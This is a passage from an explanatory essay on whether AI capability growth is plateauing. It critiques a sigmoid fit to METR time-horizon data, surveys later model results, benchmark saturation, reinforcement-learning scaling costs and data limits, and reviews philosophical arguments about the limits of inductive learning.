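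To show that such a process can look exponential for a long time, they proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of k identical S-curves with midpoints at regular intervals. Before the first midpoint, capability grows roughly like exp(kx), where x is time. After the last midpoint, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. In between, it is roughly

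exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

where α is the interval between midpoints. The growth rate implied by this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily as each method matures. With three methods, it is about 3 at the start, 2 between the first and second midpoints, 1 between the second and third, and close to zero afterwards.

### What is wrong with the fit

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each curve and METR's estimates. The last column below shows the square root of that error, which is the typical size of a miss in minutes.

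| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The comparison favours the single sigmoid, which seems to win easily, because the researchers chose its values to minimise exactly this error, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. On a logarithmic scale, being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one, but in minutes, errors on the newest models make up almost all of the total. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10 per cent adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting a horizon of zero for the original GPT-4, which scored 5.4 minutes,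 adds only about 29. The fitted inflection point therefore depends mainly on a few models from 2025. Castro and colleagues had fitted their epidemic data on a logarithmic scale to avoid giving too much weight to the latest days.

The bottom row of the table shows the same problem. A model with two exponential parts contains METR's single exponential as a special case, since its reasoning part can shrink to almost nothing, so its error should be no larger than METR's. It is eight times as large because the researchers fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks but scored them in minutes. Ranking the models this way doesn't show which kind of growth is more likely.

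All five errors are also in-sample, meaning the researchers tested the curves on the data used to fit them. The single sigmoid has three adjustable numbers, one more than an exponential, and with a very high ceiling it is practically an exponential. A sigmoid fitted by the same rule can therefore never fit that data noticeably worse. A fairer test would fit both curves to models released before 2025 and check their predictions for 2025, although 15 models are too few for a precise answer.

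A different weakness of the theorem is that it assumes the slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of a single S-curve only falls. Multiplying curves adds their growth rates, so the growth rate of any fixed set of them can only fall too. The simplified version also treats every method as improving exponentially from the beginning, so reasoning training would contribute to progress years before anybody used it. The model fitted to METR's data avoids this by adding 1 to the reasoning part, which lets growth speed up for a while when reasoning arrives. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the model that produced the dates. That model must also level off eventually, whatever the data look like, because it has only two parts.

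Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge most of this. They describe their errors as in-sample and their comparison as unfair, and they say the multiplication of base and reasoning capability still needs testing. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and do not believe data alone can rule out either possibility. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They are right about the fragility, since the same 15 models are compatible with many different futures. But dating an inflection point to a particular day suggests far more precision than the data allow.

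### What the next models scored

The single sigmoid was out of date before it was published. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results with a score of 289 minutes on the original tasks, well above the implied ceiling of about 200. The interval around that score ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so on its own it was weak evidence. Stronger evidence soon followed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected figures as about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added eleven days after the date on the paper. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Astral Codex Ten puts the sigmoid forecast first in its collection of plateaus that people called too early.

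METR's own long-run trend was also too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached about 3.8 hours when Opus 4.6 came out in early February. The 89-day doubling time estimated from models since 2024 would have given about 5.3 hours. Both projections are less than half of METR's figure for Opus 4.6, though estimates that high are very uncertain because the test had so few long tasks.

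The two-part model lasted longer, with a forecast that stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and only then began to level off. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By then the seven-month trend would have reached only ten or eleven hours, and the 89-day trend about 50 hours. The best forecast therefore came from extending the most recent trend, which was also the steepest.

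Supporters of the two-part model could reply that a further breakthrough must have arrived in 2026, since the model predicts a plateau only if none does. That reply would be testable only if they had specified in advance what counts as a breakthrough. Modis's approach to forecasting suggests a different reading, because he treated any kind of event that recurred during the recorded period, including competitors' launches of powerful new products, as part of the normal conditions for growth. New training methods arrived several times between 2019 and 2025. A curve fitted to those years already includes their effects, so by this reasoning, extending it assumes that more of them will come.

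Another METR study, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The theorem's fixed set of multiplied S-curves could not speed up like this. However, outsiders cannot easily check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

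METR's November measurements also include results that the time horizon can't capture, from some new tasks that depend on judgement and have no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show low ability, but they don't yet show a plateau, which would need repeated measurements over time. An unbroken exponential on checkable tasks is therefore compatible with slow progress elsewhere.

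### Had base capability flattened?

The base capability part of the two-part model can be tested separately. Ge and colleagues use "base capability" to mean what a model can do with reasoning switched off. If it passed its inflection point in November 2024, it was then at half its ceiling and could at most double afterwards. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and several partner groups have measured something very similar to base capability.

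In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 (released in 2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. They prevented the models from writing a chain of thought (CoT), a reasoning model's written steps. They estimated time horizons much as METR does, although for some benchmarks they had to rely on an AI model's estimates of how long people would take.

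Models' time horizon without written reasoning doubled every 373 days between 2019 and 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 167 to 691 days. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes. Leaving out any single model barely changed the trend. Ward and colleagues compare this with a doubling time of 182 days for METR's tasks, on which models may reason in writing. They note that the two trends diverge after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

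This supports Ge and colleagues' argument that reasoning drove most of the recent improvement, which does seem to be the case. The yearly doubling counts against their claim that progress has flattened, but it is not decisive, because a single trend line through seven years of models could hide a slowdown in the last year or two.

Results from the next major model make a recent slowdown less likely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, tested Astra on 37 of the same benchmarks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. When the models answered without writing any steps, accuracy rose from 64 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 89 per cent for Astra on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It rose from 39 to 77 per cent on competition mathematics and from 1 to 55 per cent on the visual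 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

Turning these scores into a time horizon is much harder. Astra got at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. The standard calculation on the short-answer benchmarks gave an estimate of two and a half hours, with no usable upper limit. The researchers considered this far too high, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. That brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour.

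A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows whether Astra would really score zero on such problems, and concluded only that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That is the safer conclusion. Even 8 minutes would be more than twice GPT-5.5's estimate, and so more than the two-part model allows, but GPT-5.5's interval runs from under a minute to about an hour, so the horizons alone can't prove that Astra exceeds the model's limit. The rise in accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on imaginary problems, and it is hard to reconcile with base capability that levelled off after 2024.

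The test also casts doubt on the division into two parts. Training a model to reason in writing may also improve the answers it gives without reasoning in writing first. If so, better reasoning training would raise base capability too, and the two parts would not have separate ceilings.

### What a failed forecast rules out

When a record passes a predicted ceiling, it rules out that ceiling and every lower one. METR's time horizon has risen to about a working week, so it had no ceiling at three hours or at twelve. But ceilings of 100 hours and 10,000 hours would have produced nearly the same record up to the middle of 2026, so the failure of the February forecast gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

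The failed plateau forecast doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. METR's long-run exponential also missed, and the faster trend that did better covers less than three years. The failure also doesn't show that the next person to predict a plateau will be wrong. Each doubling brings the horizon closer to whatever ceiling exists, so a forecast that failed at three hours could succeed at 300. For a trend whose causes are unknown, Astral Codex Ten falls back on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. That estimate doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

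A forecaster can calculate when a given ceiling would become visible. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, doubles every 3.6 months and follows a logistic curve. If the ceiling is 400 hours, or ten working weeks, the horizon will be half of what the early exponential predicts in about eleven months. If the ceiling is 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work, reaching that point will take three years. An unbroken trend through 2027 would therefore be good evidence against a 400-hour ceiling but almost none against a 40,000-hour ceiling.

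## What other signs separate a pause from an exhausted method, and what do they show now?

Forecasters can learn little about a curve's ceiling from past progress, so they need other evidence. They can check whether the test still measures progress, compare gains with the resources used to achieve them, measure ceilings in repeated experiments, look for limits predicted by theory, and track which problems remain unsolved despite repeated attempts. In a pause, the method can still improve, and progress later resumes, for example when chips become available again. An exhausted method stays near its ceiling however much effort goes into it.

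### Has the test flattened, or the technology?

A flat score is evidence about AI only if the test can still register improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based tests of language models. It defines a test as saturated when the best models score near the highest level that seems attainable and the test can no longer reliably tell them apart. If the best models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the test has stagnated. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or contain faulty questions.

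Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a "paradigm shift" could make a stagnated test useful again. Their examples are reasoning models and models that use tools, neither of which involves a new principle of learning.

To compare tests, they measure how tightly the top five scores cluster:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how far apart two equally good models might score by chance. The index is 1 when the two scores are tied and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high. Tests with more questions tended to have a lower index.

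Despite the definition, the index hardly depends on how high the scores are. On a test of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth scores 88, the index is 0.94. If they scored 40 and 38 per cent, it would be 0.97, even though every model would fail most of the questions. The 29 tests may therefore include tests on which scores have stalled at a low level, as well as saturated ones.

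The count also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. With the actual number, the index for scores of 90 and 88 per cent would be 0.13 instead of 0.94. When they tried this on their own data, only 18 per cent of the tests stayed in the same category (out of five), though the ranking of the tests changed little. Their evidence about which tests are more saturated is therefore firmer than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

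Leading models can also become hard to tell apart while all of them are improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 the best models from four companies were rated between 1,481 and 1,503. On the chess rating scale that Arena imitates, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 per cent of the votes. But the top rating in early 2023 was 1,322, which is 181 points below the top rating in March 2026, and a model with that lead would win about 74 per cent.

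METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but any given set of tasks can measure it only up to a point. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If METR had kept using those tasks, its chart might well have levelled off somewhere above 16 hours even if AI had kept improving. Missing measurements can also mislead. In mid-2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without published time horizons, and warned readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

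Once AI scores near the maximum on a test, measuring further progress takes a harder one. If scores are rising on the harder test, AI hasn't reached a plateau. A real plateau would also appear on new tests where scores are still well below the maximum. If it then lasted through several changes in training, it would be more likely that the method was exhausted.

In 2026, scores mostly kept rising on tests that still left room for improvement. On METR's longer tasks, models had time horizons of about a working week by November. Stanford HAI reports that leading models had gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions chosen to be hard for AI. Most of the flat scores that can be explained so far were caused by the tests themselves. For example, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had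 faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

### What does each gain cost?

Progress per year can look steady while each step becomes more expensive, because AI companies have spent more every year. Comparing gains with inputs helps separate two causes of a plateau. If chips run short, inputs stop growing, but extra chips would still bring the usual improvement. If a method is running out, improvements shrink even though inputs keep growing. Returns on computing power diminish even when a method is working well, so it is useful to compare the gain from one tenfold increase in computing power with the gain from the next.

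By this measure, AI as a whole showed no sign of exhaustion in 2025. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, or tenfold about every 23 months. Combined with Epoch AI's rates of progress, this implies a gain of about 16 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index per tenfold increase in capacity before April 2024, and about 30 points after it. The comparison is crude, because it assumes that capacity grew evenly and counts chips used to answer users' questions as well as those used to train models. It also leaves out spending on researchers and data.

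The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the gains from reinforcement learning had taken unusually little computation and would soon take much more. Ord used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed scores on a mathematics contest rising with the computation used for each question and for reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in computation per question raised the score from about 20 to about 80 per cent. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same improvement would need about 10,000 times as much training.

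Companies could accept such poor returns at first because they used very little reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. The table shows how the cost changes as they use more of it.

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

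Ord took Grok 4, released in July 2025, as a sign that companies had reached the third row. He estimated that by then they had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total cost by about 500,000, which is more than anyone can pay.

The arithmetic is sound, but the slope comes from OpenAI's charts for one contest, which left the numbers off the computing axis. Ord's slope also implies a slowdown that has not appeared. If a company's reinforcement learning compute grew 3.3 times in a year, its score on that contest would rise by only about 8 percentage points. Yet in September 2026 Epoch AI's index still showed reasoning models improving about as fast as before. Either companies increased reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power, or better methods and pretraining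 supplied much of the improvement. Companies publish too little about their spending for outsiders to tell which.

Better methods arrive unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, investigated where past efficiency gains came from. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements from small models to see how much each one mattered. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, with transformers.

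Experiments on small models had missed this because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Suppose that error falls as compute^(−a) for an LSTM and as compute^(−b) for a transformer, where b is larger than a. Let C be the transformer's compute, measured as a multiple of the level at which both networks do equally well. An LSTM then needs C^(b/a) to match it, so the transformer's advantage is

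C^(b/a − 1)

If b were 20 per cent larger than a, the transformer would be 1.6 times as efficient at ten times the starting level, and 16 times as efficient at a million times the starting level.

Part of the measured progress in algorithms therefore came from building bigger models around an idea from 2017. If a chip shortage stopped models from growing, measured efficiency would also improve more slowly, and a pause in supply could be mistaken for a shortage of ideas. The result also means that several years without a major new method would be normal, like the long waits Sood and Tellis found in lamps and displays. However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small networks to large ones, and the period they studied ended before reasoning models appeared.

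### Ceilings measured in training runs

The history of a technology happens only once, but researchers can repeat a training run with one thing changed. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to compare training recipes, and fitted an S-curve to each run:

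score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute, instead of time, on the horizontal axis.

In the formula, some improvements raise A, the ceiling on the model's score. Others reduce M or increase B, so the model reaches the same ceiling with less compute. The table compares two imaginary recipes that both start from a score of 20 per cent, with B equal to 1.

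| Processor hours | Recipe with a ceiling of 50% and M of 1,000 hours | Recipe with a ceiling of 70% and M of 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 68% |

A developer who compared the recipes after 1,000 hours would choose the one with the lower ceiling. When that recipe later stopped working, the developer might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning as a whole had stopped working.

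In the real experiments, many common choices, such as how to average the training loss and how to order the problems, mostly affected efficiency. Calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Larger models and more room for written reasoning also raised it. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor hours closely predicted the second half.

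If reinforcement learning were exhausted, developers would still find changes that save compute, but none that raise the ceiling, the score at which further training stops helping. Khatri and colleagues found several changes that raised it, and one of them, a change in numerical precision, was far smaller than adding a new training stage. So a flat training run in 2025 was weak evidence that the method had run out. But each ceiling applied to one starting model and one set of problems, and a score can never exceed 100 per cent. The experiments also used models less capable than the best of 2026, whose developers have published little about their own ceilings.

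Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, has shown less encouraging results in pretraining. Stanford HAI reports that mixing it with real data can make pretraining five to ten times faster, which saves compute, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Models trained only on synthetic data have done well at small sizes and on narrow tasks, but the gains haven't carried over to large general-purpose models.

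Careful selection of real data has also saved a great deal of compute. OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Grok 4, yet matches it on several benchmarks, partly because its developers removed duplicates and poor text. But a small model catching up with a big one doesn't show how much better the biggest models could become.

### Limits that theory predicts

While a method is still improving, engineers sometimes learn that it will fail. In his study of the most famous case, *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for when science implies that the current technology will fail under future conditions, or that a very different one would work much better. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so past performance gives no warning.

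In the 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly close to the speed of sound, where propellers are inefficient. It also implied that compressors and turbines could be much more efficient than existing ones. In 1928 Frank Whittle, a cadet at a Royal Air Force college, wrote a thesis about flying at high altitude at 500 miles an hour, several times as fast as the fighters of the day. He applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran an engine in 1937. Hans von Ohain independently developed a turbojet in Germany, and an aircraft powered by one flew in August 1939, four months after a propeller aircraft had set a new speed record.

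The speed record alone gave forecasters no reason to expect a new kind of engine. People who understood the theory had a reason to look for one, and knew roughly at what speed propellers would stop being useful. If a plateau is only a pause, theory should show that the method can still improve a lot, whereas an exhausted method should be performing close to a calculable limit.

Such calculations can be wrong, as the 1977 forecast for optical chip-making was, because some of their numbers may describe current practice. A predicted limit is therefore more credible when it depends on a law of nature than when it depends on what engineers can do at the time.

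The nearest equivalent for today's AI is the expected shortage of text. Stanford HAI cites projections by Epoch AI that developers could use up the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some leading researchers think the good text has already run out, which is known as "peak data". As with propellers, the warning came while the method was still improving. Companies have been increasing their use of text far faster than people write it, so pretraining that always needs more new text must eventually slow down.

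However, how much a model can learn from a given amount of text depends on current practice, as the lens sizes of 1977 did. OLMo's developers got more out of their text by selecting it better, and others may find ways to reuse text or learn more from each example. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems also needs much less human writing. The shortage of text is a good reason to expect one way of scaling to end, but it applies to one training stage, not to inductive learning as a whole. Unlike Whittle's evidence, it also doesn't indicate what would work better.

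### Problems that pile up

The modern use of "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they already accept. Some puzzles turn into anomalies, results that the framework should explain but doesn't. If important anomalies accumulate and the best people in the field can't resolve them, scientists begin to doubt the framework and become willing to replace it.

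A single anomaly proves very little, because every framework has some. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth. In about 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the calculations, not the theory. Leverrier later used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to predict an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. When he found a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, he suspected another unseen planet, and astronomers searched for it for decades. The problem looked like the one with Uranus, but solving it took a new theory, Einstein's general relativity.

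Mitchell's *AI Is Great at “Normal Science,” but Breakthroughs Still Belong to People* reports on a talk in which Keith McCormick, a visiting professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, applied Kuhn's idea to AI. He argued that AI needs a new scientific breakthrough because anomalies are appearing, such as language models forgetting earlier parts of a conversation, struggling with spatial reasoning and giving confident answers that are wrong. McCormick also noticed that users tend to blame their own prompts when a model fails, and took this as a sign that confidence in the approach is still high.

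Kuhn described a similar habit among scientists, who blame the researcher for an unsolved puzzle before they blame the theory. But people do this whether a framework is healthy or in trouble, so the habit isn't evidence of whether AI is near a limit.

McCormick's examples show that current models have weaknesses, but only tracking those weaknesses over time could show that they are accumulating. In a pause, developers would eventually solve most of the old problems with the existing method or modest changes to it. If the method were exhausted, important problems would remain unsolved through several generations of models despite developers' hard work, and new problems would add to them.

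Several well-known weaknesses have shrunk quickly. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test a kind of spatial reasoning. Stanford HAI reports that the success rate on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12 per cent to 66 per cent, within 6 percentage points of human performance.

Other problems are better candidates for anomalies. In early 2026 the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for people, though AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Robots succeeded at 89 per cent of tasks in one software simulation but at 12 per cent of real household tasks. The robots might have failed because they had too little data about the physical world, which would make their failures a poor test of the learning principle.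 Confident errors are the strongest of McCormick's examples, because they have persisted through every generation of language models.

A dated list of solved and unsolved problems would be more useful than a collection of current failures. It would record when people first noticed each problem, how much work developers had put into it and, for solved problems, whether the solution needed more scaling, a new training stage, a new architecture or something larger. Many of the failures that critics pointed out in earlier models would now be listed as solved. Without such a list, people tend to remember the unsolved failures, so anomalies can seem to accumulate even when developers are solving them quickly.

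### Why two Stanford reports seem to disagree

In 2026, two reports from Stanford gave apparently opposite accounts of AI progress. In April, the AI Index concluded that capability was not plateauing. In November, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years, concluded that scaling was running into limits on data and computing power. Stanford HAI, the institute behind the AI Index, also administers AI100 (Winter, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*).

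The AI Index's conclusion is about outputs, such as test scores and the tasks AI can complete, while the AI100 conclusion is about inputs. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12-member AI100 panel found that developers were short of new high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models cost too much. The panel expected further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

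Each report also contains the other's main point. The AI Index's chapter on inputs covers "peak data" and finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace real data in pretraining. The AI100 panel ends its list of conclusions, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, by calling the pace of the past five years unprecedented. The panel thought the next five years would be just as surprising if that pace continued. It did not predict a plateau in capability, although the headline of Constantin's article alone might suggest that it did.

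Outputs can keep rising while one input runs short if developers use that input better or replace it with another. AI100's panel expects reasoning to help in this way. But reasoning helps more with the shortage of data than with the cost of computing, because a model that works longer on each question uses more computing power to answer it.

Money is the main constraint on computing power. The AI Index estimates that total capacity reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so companies could still build and buy chips in enormous numbers. But the AI100 panel could not see AI's economic effect in national statistics or in companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". If investors lost patience, spending would fall and progress might flatten for lack of buyers, as it did with rocket planes, even though the method still worked.

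Reported parameter counts, one measure of inputs, are also an unreliable sign of whether scaling has ended. In the AI Index's data, the largest reported models have stayed at around a trillion parameters for three years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the size of their leading models, and independent estimates of training compute have kept rising.

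## Is there a limit that inductive learning cannot pass?

Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that inductive learning has a limit that no amount of data or computing power would overcome. Such a limit would differ from a shortage of text, chips or money, which could slow any method. Erik Larson thinks inductive learning cannot produce explanations, and David Deutsch thinks knowledge doesn't grow by induction at all. Judea Pearl argues that observing the world doesn't show what would happen if someone changed it. François Chollet argues that skill gained from data is different from the ability to learn new things. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

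### Larson on explanations

Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that neither induction nor deduction can supply the guesses at explanations that people make all the time. According to Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021), he also holds that combining the two doesn't help. That is the boldest part of his argument, since most practical AI systems combine several methods.

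Larson knew of earlier attempts to program abduction but dismissed them. In an interview in The Next Web (2021), he described the abductive logic programming of the 1980s and 1990s as a variant of deduction. He classed Bayesian networks, which calculate how probable different causes are, as induction, and in his book he calls such methods "abduction in name only". In a typical system of either kind, a person lists the possible causes and the program chooses among them, so the program never has to invent one.

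According to a review from the Independent Institute, the book argues that computers don't have human-level intelligence because it requires abduction, which nobody knows how to program. The conclusion doesn't follow, because developers can train abilities that they don't know how to program. Nobody could write down rules for recognising a sofa in a photograph, but neural networks learned to recognise one.

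Training can also lead a network to represent what looks like a hidden cause. The New Atlantis describes a network that Alec Radford of OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Nobody had labelled the reviews by mood, but the network learned to track whether a reviewer was pleased or angry because that helped it predict the text. Sutskever has argued that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced it. Larson could answer that a reviewer's mood, unlike Neptune, was not a new idea.

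### Deutsch on conjecture

Deutsch, a physicist, also rejects induction as an account of human knowledge. In the 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at theories and then use observations and argument to eliminate the bad ones, rather than deriving theories from observations. Deutsch points out that for decades, every year he saw on a calendar began with 19. Extending that pattern would have predicted another 19 for the year 2000, but he expected a 20 because he understood how people count years.

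The philosopher Nelson Goodman had given a more general version of the problem. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which give different predictions for emeralds first examined in 2030. Any reason to prefer "green" has to come from something other than the evidence. An essay in the journal Glass Bead uses Goodman's puzzle, and a related argument by Hilary Putnam, to argue against the idea that induction alone could produce a general intelligence.

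Deutsch argues that the laws of physics imply that artificial general intelligence is possible, but that nobody yet understands creativity well enough to build it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he wants such a machine to be free to make its own conjectures. He thinks a principle of learning is missing, and supplying one would be the largest of the three sizes of change.

One reader on the forum LessWrong replied, in *link david deutsch on why we dont have agi yet*, that Deutsch's knowledge of calendars also came from experience, since parents and teachers explain dates to children. That explains how Deutsch learned the system, but not how anyone invented it. Another reader there, discussing the 2012 essay in *Creative blocks*, argued that coming up with new solutions must involve some form of search. This is a better reply, because reinforcement learning already works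 by trying answers and discarding the failures, which is close to Popper's conjecture and criticism. But somebody, usually the developer in today's training, still has to choose the problem and decide what counts as failure.

### Pearl on cause and effect

Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop Bayesian networks, makes the only one of the four arguments that rests on a theorem. Suppose half of a group of patients choose to take a drug, and 80 per cent of those who take it recover, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The drug may have caused the difference, or it may do nothing and healthier patients may have been more likely to take it.

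| | If the drug works | If healthier patients chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among those who took it | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among those who did not | 40% | 40% |
| Recovery if doctors gave it to everyone | 80% | 60% |

The top two rows are identical, so a million more patient records of the same kind would not show which column is true. *The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, places questions about what an action would do on a higher rung of a "ladder of causation" than questions about what tends to go with what. Answering the first kind with data from the lower rung requires some assumption about causes.

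An experiment can tell the two explanations apart. If doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, health no longer affects who takes it, and the two explanations predict different recovery rates. Pearl's theorem therefore limits learning by observation, which is part of induction in the narrow sense. A system that learns from the results of its own actions is running experiments. Even a model trained only on text can learn causal facts, because people have written down the results of their experiments. Pearl accepted this in a 2023 interview.

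Learning what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment is harder still. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may be useless, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial data can't distinguish these cases, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Human scientists face the same limit. They get past it with theories about how the drug works, so the question is again where theories come from.

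### Chollet on skill and learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. With enough practice or enough hand-written rules, developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task such as chess, and the result may be useless for anything else. Intelligence, in Chollet's definition, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

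intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of: difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill but one needs ten times as much experience, that system scores about a tenth as high, provided that neither started with much built-in knowledge. More training data raises skill, but it also raises the amount of experience in the score's denominator.

The usual reply is that training on data can give a model the ability to learn as well as particular skills. Since 2020, large language models have been able to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Chollet's argument is easier to test than Larson's or Deutsch's, and he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into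 the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old ones should help little.

### Solomonoff's theory of induction

Larson and Deutsch both assume that an inductive method can't contain a hypothesis until somebody thinks of it. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described one that contains every hypothesis a computer could represent. He treated each possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gave shorter programs more weight:

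weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)
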